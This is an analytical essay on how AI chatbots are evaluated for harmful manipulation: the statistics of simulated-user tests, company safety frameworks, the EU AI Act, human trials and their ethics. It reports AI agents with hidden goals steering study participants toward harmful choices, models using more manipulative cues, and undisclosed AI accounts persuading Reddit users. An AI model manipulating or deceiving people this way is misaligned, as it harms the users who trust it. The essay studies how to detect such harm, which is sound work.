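A manipulative reply in a simulated conversation shows that the system can produce one, but a test that finds none shows only that these simulated users didn't provoke one. If 1,000 simulated conversations contain no manipulation, the true rate in conversations of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would manipulate users in 3,000 of them. The 0.3% limit applies to real conversations only if real users behave like the simulated ones.

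A failed test can also mislead. The judge may have mistaken a forceful argument for manipulation, or the scenario may be so contrived that no user would create it. A tester can check for both by reading the transcript. Reading transcripts can't confirm a pass in the same way, because the conversations that would have revealed a problem may never have taken place.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often the test catches harmful systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 candidate systems would exceed the harm threshold if a company released them. A simulated test flags 70% of these and 20% of the others. It therefore flags 70 harmful systems and 180 acceptable ones, and passes 30 harmful systems and 720 acceptable ones. Of the 750 systems that pass, 30 are harmful, so a system that passes still has a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold. In general:

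*P*(harmful | pass) = *b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *b* is the share of candidate systems that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful systems the test flags, and *f* is the share of acceptable systems it flags.

A tester has to estimate *s* from systems already known to be harmful. If the 70% comes from a test that flagged seven of ten such systems, its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. The chance that a system that passes is harmful could then be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The table shows this chance for different values of *b* and *s*, with *f* kept at 20%.

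| Share of candidates that are harmful | Test flags 35% of harmful systems | Test flags 70% | Test flags 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 14% | 4% |

The share of candidate systems that are harmful matters as much as the quality of the test. That share probably changes as models become more capable, so passing the same test may be less reassuring for the next generation of systems, even if the test still catches the same proportion of harmful ones.

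A second simulator would help if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, a system that passed both tests would have a 1.5% chance of being harmful. But if the second simulator made errors on exactly the same systems as the first, the chance would stay at 4%.

Developers can also make a pass less informative by using the test to guide their changes. Suppose they adjust every flagged system until it passes, but the adjustments only change how the systems affect simulated people, not real ones. All 1,000 systems would then pass, including the 100 harmful ones, so a passing system would again have a 10% chance of being harmful. Developers can guard against this by reserving some simulated users and scenarios for a final test that nobody uses during development.

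The same invented test would be quite useful for deciding which systems to put through human trials. A flagged system has a 28% chance of being harmful, seven times that of a system that passes. By running human trials only on the 250 flagged systems, a company could find 70 of the 100 harmful ones with a quarter of the trials needed to test every system. It would also need to test a random sample of the systems that passed, to estimate how many harmful ones the simulation misses.

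### The missing set of known cases

A tester could estimate *s* and *f* from a set of AI systems with known effects on people, but nobody appears to have published one. Such a set would need systems on both sides of a harm threshold, human results obtained with the same method, and simulated results for every system. Google DeepMind's comparison of real and simulated people covers one model with two sets of harmful instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 19 models and almost 77,000 people, but it measured persuasion on political issues, not harm. Testers could still run simulated people against whichever of the 19 models remain available and check whether the simulation correctly ranks how persuasive they are.

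Building the set would be expensive. If a tenth of systems are harmful, finding ten harmful ones would take about 100 human trials. At 610 participants per trial, the number Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro's release, that would require 61,000 people. Ten harmful systems would still leave the interval as wide as in the example. If the test caught 70 of 100 known harmful systems, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, and the chance that a passing system is harmful would narrow to between about 3% and 5%.

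Testers could reduce the cost by making systems harmful on purpose, for example by instructing them to manipulate. But a simulator may detect an openly manipulative system more easily than one that learned in training to flatter people slightly too much. The measured value of *s* would then be too high for the systems that developers most need to identify.

Several companies could share the work of running human studies. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies with its method. If other developers used these materials and published their results, it would be easier to compare how different systems affect people.

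### Google's rules and the evidence behind its releases

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including some with human participants.

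Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

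If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company considers the risk acceptable and can release the model. The company therefore needs to be able to tell that a model is below the level. To leave a margin for error, it sets lower "alert thresholds" that trigger closer analysis. If a model reaches the manipulation level itself, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides on the release and may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

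The rule therefore leaves out much of what simulated tests can find. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe from weapons and from AI systems that escape human control, but it introduced none for manipulation. A chatbot that made many users somewhat more dependent on it might not reach any level. In addition, the manipulation level concerns misuse, such as by a propagandist, rather than a chatbot that manipulates its users unprompted.

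Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company weighs simulated and human evidence. Simulated users helped measure propensity. To measure efficacy, the company had 610 people either talk to a model or read flip cards. The model was instructed to persuade them and could choose to use manipulation. Because the critical level concerns harmful outcomes, the company relied mainly on the efficacy study to decide whether the model had reached it.

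Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to manipulate and when only asked to help the user decide. But in the human study, the two models did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people, though both had more influence than the flip cards on most measures. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold and released it. The report gives no figure for that threshold.

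Giving more weight to the human study makes sense for a rule about outcomes. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the newer model is no more effective. If 421 people had talked to each model and about half had switched sides, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of five percentage points about 70% of the time. Several small increases in effectiveness from one model to the next could go unnoticed unless the company also compared each new model with a much older one.

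Google DeepMind has since expanded its section on manipulation from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about fifteen in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including independent external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, among others, but none on manipulation.

Some models don't get their own assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a later version of a model needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, in ways that could undermine the case for release. The company judges this partly from general benchmarks and may add lighter versions of its risk tests. A chatbot could become more flattering and better at influencing people without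 improving on any general benchmark.

### Other companies and the European Union

OpenAI tested persuasion on people before it turned to simulated targets. For its GPT-4o safety report in 2024, it surveyed more than 3,800 Americans and found that conversations with the model's voice version changed political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. A week later, almost no effect remained. OpenAI no longer counts persuasion among the severe risks it tracks, so no persuasion result, whether from simulated or real people, now triggers its release safeguards.

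xAI gives simulated people the most weight. xAI assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks as a dangerous capability, and used Grok 4.20's low success rate against a simulated partner in MakeMeSay as evidence that it posed no significant risk. This is a claim about people, but the test never involved any.

Anthropic mainly uses simulated people to elicit behaviour such as sycophancy or deception. In the automated audits described in its system cards since 2025, one model plays users who try to provoke this behaviour, and a model then scores the transcripts. These audits can support claims about how Claude behaves in such conversations and how one version compares with another. As of early 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion.

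The European Union's AI Act covers manipulation more directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

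Article 5 doesn't prescribe a test. Simulated conversations can show that a system uses deceptive techniques, but whether these techniques distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm depends on how real people respond. The words "reasonably likely" leave some room for predictions, so a regulator might accept simulated results as part of the evidence, especially where an experiment on people would itself be harmful.

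The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, particularly of large populations or important decision-makers. The code lists simulations as one method they can use, along with red-teaming and studies of human participants. It also requires evaluations to have internal and external validity. A developer can therefore submit results from simulated people, but should be able to show that the results hold outside the simulation.

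| Company or rule | How it treats manipulation | Role of simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory capability level, for misuse with severe harm | Measure propensity; a human study mainly decides |
| OpenAI | No capability threshold since April 2025 | None required |
| xAI | Dangerous capability | A low success rate against a simulated partner supports the release |
| Anthropic | No threshold as of early 2026 | Provoke behaviour in automated audits |
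| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on significantly harmful manipulation | No test method prescribed |
| EU code of practice | One of four systemic risks | Simulations allowed, subject to validity requirements |

### Human trials are an imperfect yardstick

Human trials are the standard for judging simulated people, but they have weaknesses too. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could steer 233 people towards options that were bad for them. Each participant made three financial or three emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for instance, was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

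Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help them. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal. It got 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional decisions, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. For the financial decisions, the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, a difference of 33 percentage points, while the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of 26.5. With about 39 people in each group, the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, so both estimates support the conclusion that the manipulation worked. The list of tactics made no significant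 difference to how often people switched.

Most participants did not notice that the agents were working against them. Depending on the agent and the type of decision, 76% to 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. At most 29% in any group mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although the researchers had not asked about this directly. A company that monitored a released chatbot through satisfaction ratings would probably miss this kind of harm, so it would have a harder time supporting a claim that harm had stayed below a threshold.

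Like simulated people, the participants were also playing a role. Sabour and colleagues gave them a written request and asked them to take the perspective of the user who had made it. No one lost money on a bad fitness tracker or damaged a real friendship. People may accept bad advice more readily when nothing is at stake, which would make the measured effect too large. But the researchers also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been more susceptible, and this would make the measured effect too small. The trial therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect in real life.

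Larger samples reduce the margin of error but not these problems. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute presented results from studies with nearly 100,000 people. The talk's definition of influence covers anything a person would not otherwise have done, believed or felt. That includes honest persuasion, so even precise results don't show how much of the influence was manipulation.

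In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than expert human persuaders did. But researchers disagree about how much of the persuasion measured in experiments would occur in ordinary life. Participants are paid to read the messages, give them their full attention and usually hear only one side. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from American campaigns had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in follow-ups that most of the effect had faded, which is another reason for doubt.

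A large effect in an experiment may imply very little harm if few people would encounter the message and the effect fades. Suppose a chatbot moves participants by 8 points, but only 5% of the public would ever talk to it about politics, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift in the population would be 8 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.16 points.

That argument is strongest for political campaigns, which have to compete for strangers' attention. It is much weaker for a chatbot that manipulates its own users, because they have already chosen to talk to it, often trust it and may come back every day. A single conversation in an experiment could understate the effect on them. A developer needs to know which of these dangers a test is meant to represent before deciding whether to adjust the result up or down.

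King calls Google DeepMind's materials a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but notes that behaviour in the company's laboratory studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. A simulator that matched those studies perfectly would predict how paid volunteers respond in an experiment, but not necessarily how people behave outside one.

### People who cannot ethically take part

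The best argument for simulated people is that some tests would be wrong to run on real ones. Researchers can't ethically assign a child to a chatbot that encourages secrecy from parents, or a suicidal person to one that might worsen their condition. Consent doesn't solve the problem, since children can't give it on their own and people in crisis may not be able to judge the risk. If the system would otherwise be released untested, even a crude simulation may prevent harm.

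Researchers already limit their trials for this reason. Besides screening participants, Sabour and colleagues used invented situations and afterwards explained the deception and the best choices to participants. Google DeepMind's trials go through an ethics committee that includes outside academics. King writes that the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes settings, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

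Running tests secretly in ordinary life would avoid the artificial setting but deprive people of the choice to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on Reddit's r/changemyview, using AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments without telling users. Some accounts claimed to be trauma survivors. In a draft, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish the results.

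The obstacle to testing people at risk also makes it hard to validate simulations of them. Without human data, nobody can tell whether a simulated 13-year-old gives in too easily or not easily enough. A developer could validate a simulator on healthy adults and then use it for children, but this assumes that its errors are the same for both groups. Testers can at least check whether its errors change among adults. Suppose a simulator overstates the effect by 1 point for adults who are rarely lonely, by 2 points for those who are sometimes lonely and by 4 for those who are often lonely. There would be little reason to trust it for someone in a crisis, who is outside the range of the data.

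Elicitation avoids part of this problem, because a simulated teenager can draw out a dangerous reply even if it doesn't react to that reply as a real teenager would. The developer can then set a limit on what the system does rather than on its predicted effect. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people would follow the advice. Google DeepMind did something similar for child safety with Gemini 3 Flash, which had to meet launch thresholds developed by specialist teams. But simulated teenagers may still miss dangerous replies that real ones would provoke, so developers need clinicians, teachers and records of real conversations to suggest situations to test.

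Researchers can still run some human experiments because these reduce people's exposure to risk. If a company already offers a chatbot that may encourage dependence, researchers could randomly give some willing adult users a version with stronger protections and compare them with those who keep the original. They would have to monitor both groups and stop the trial if either came to harm. The comparison would show how much harm the protections prevent and provide some of the human data that simulations of vulnerable users lack. But a company can run such a trial only after release, when people have already been exposed to the original version.
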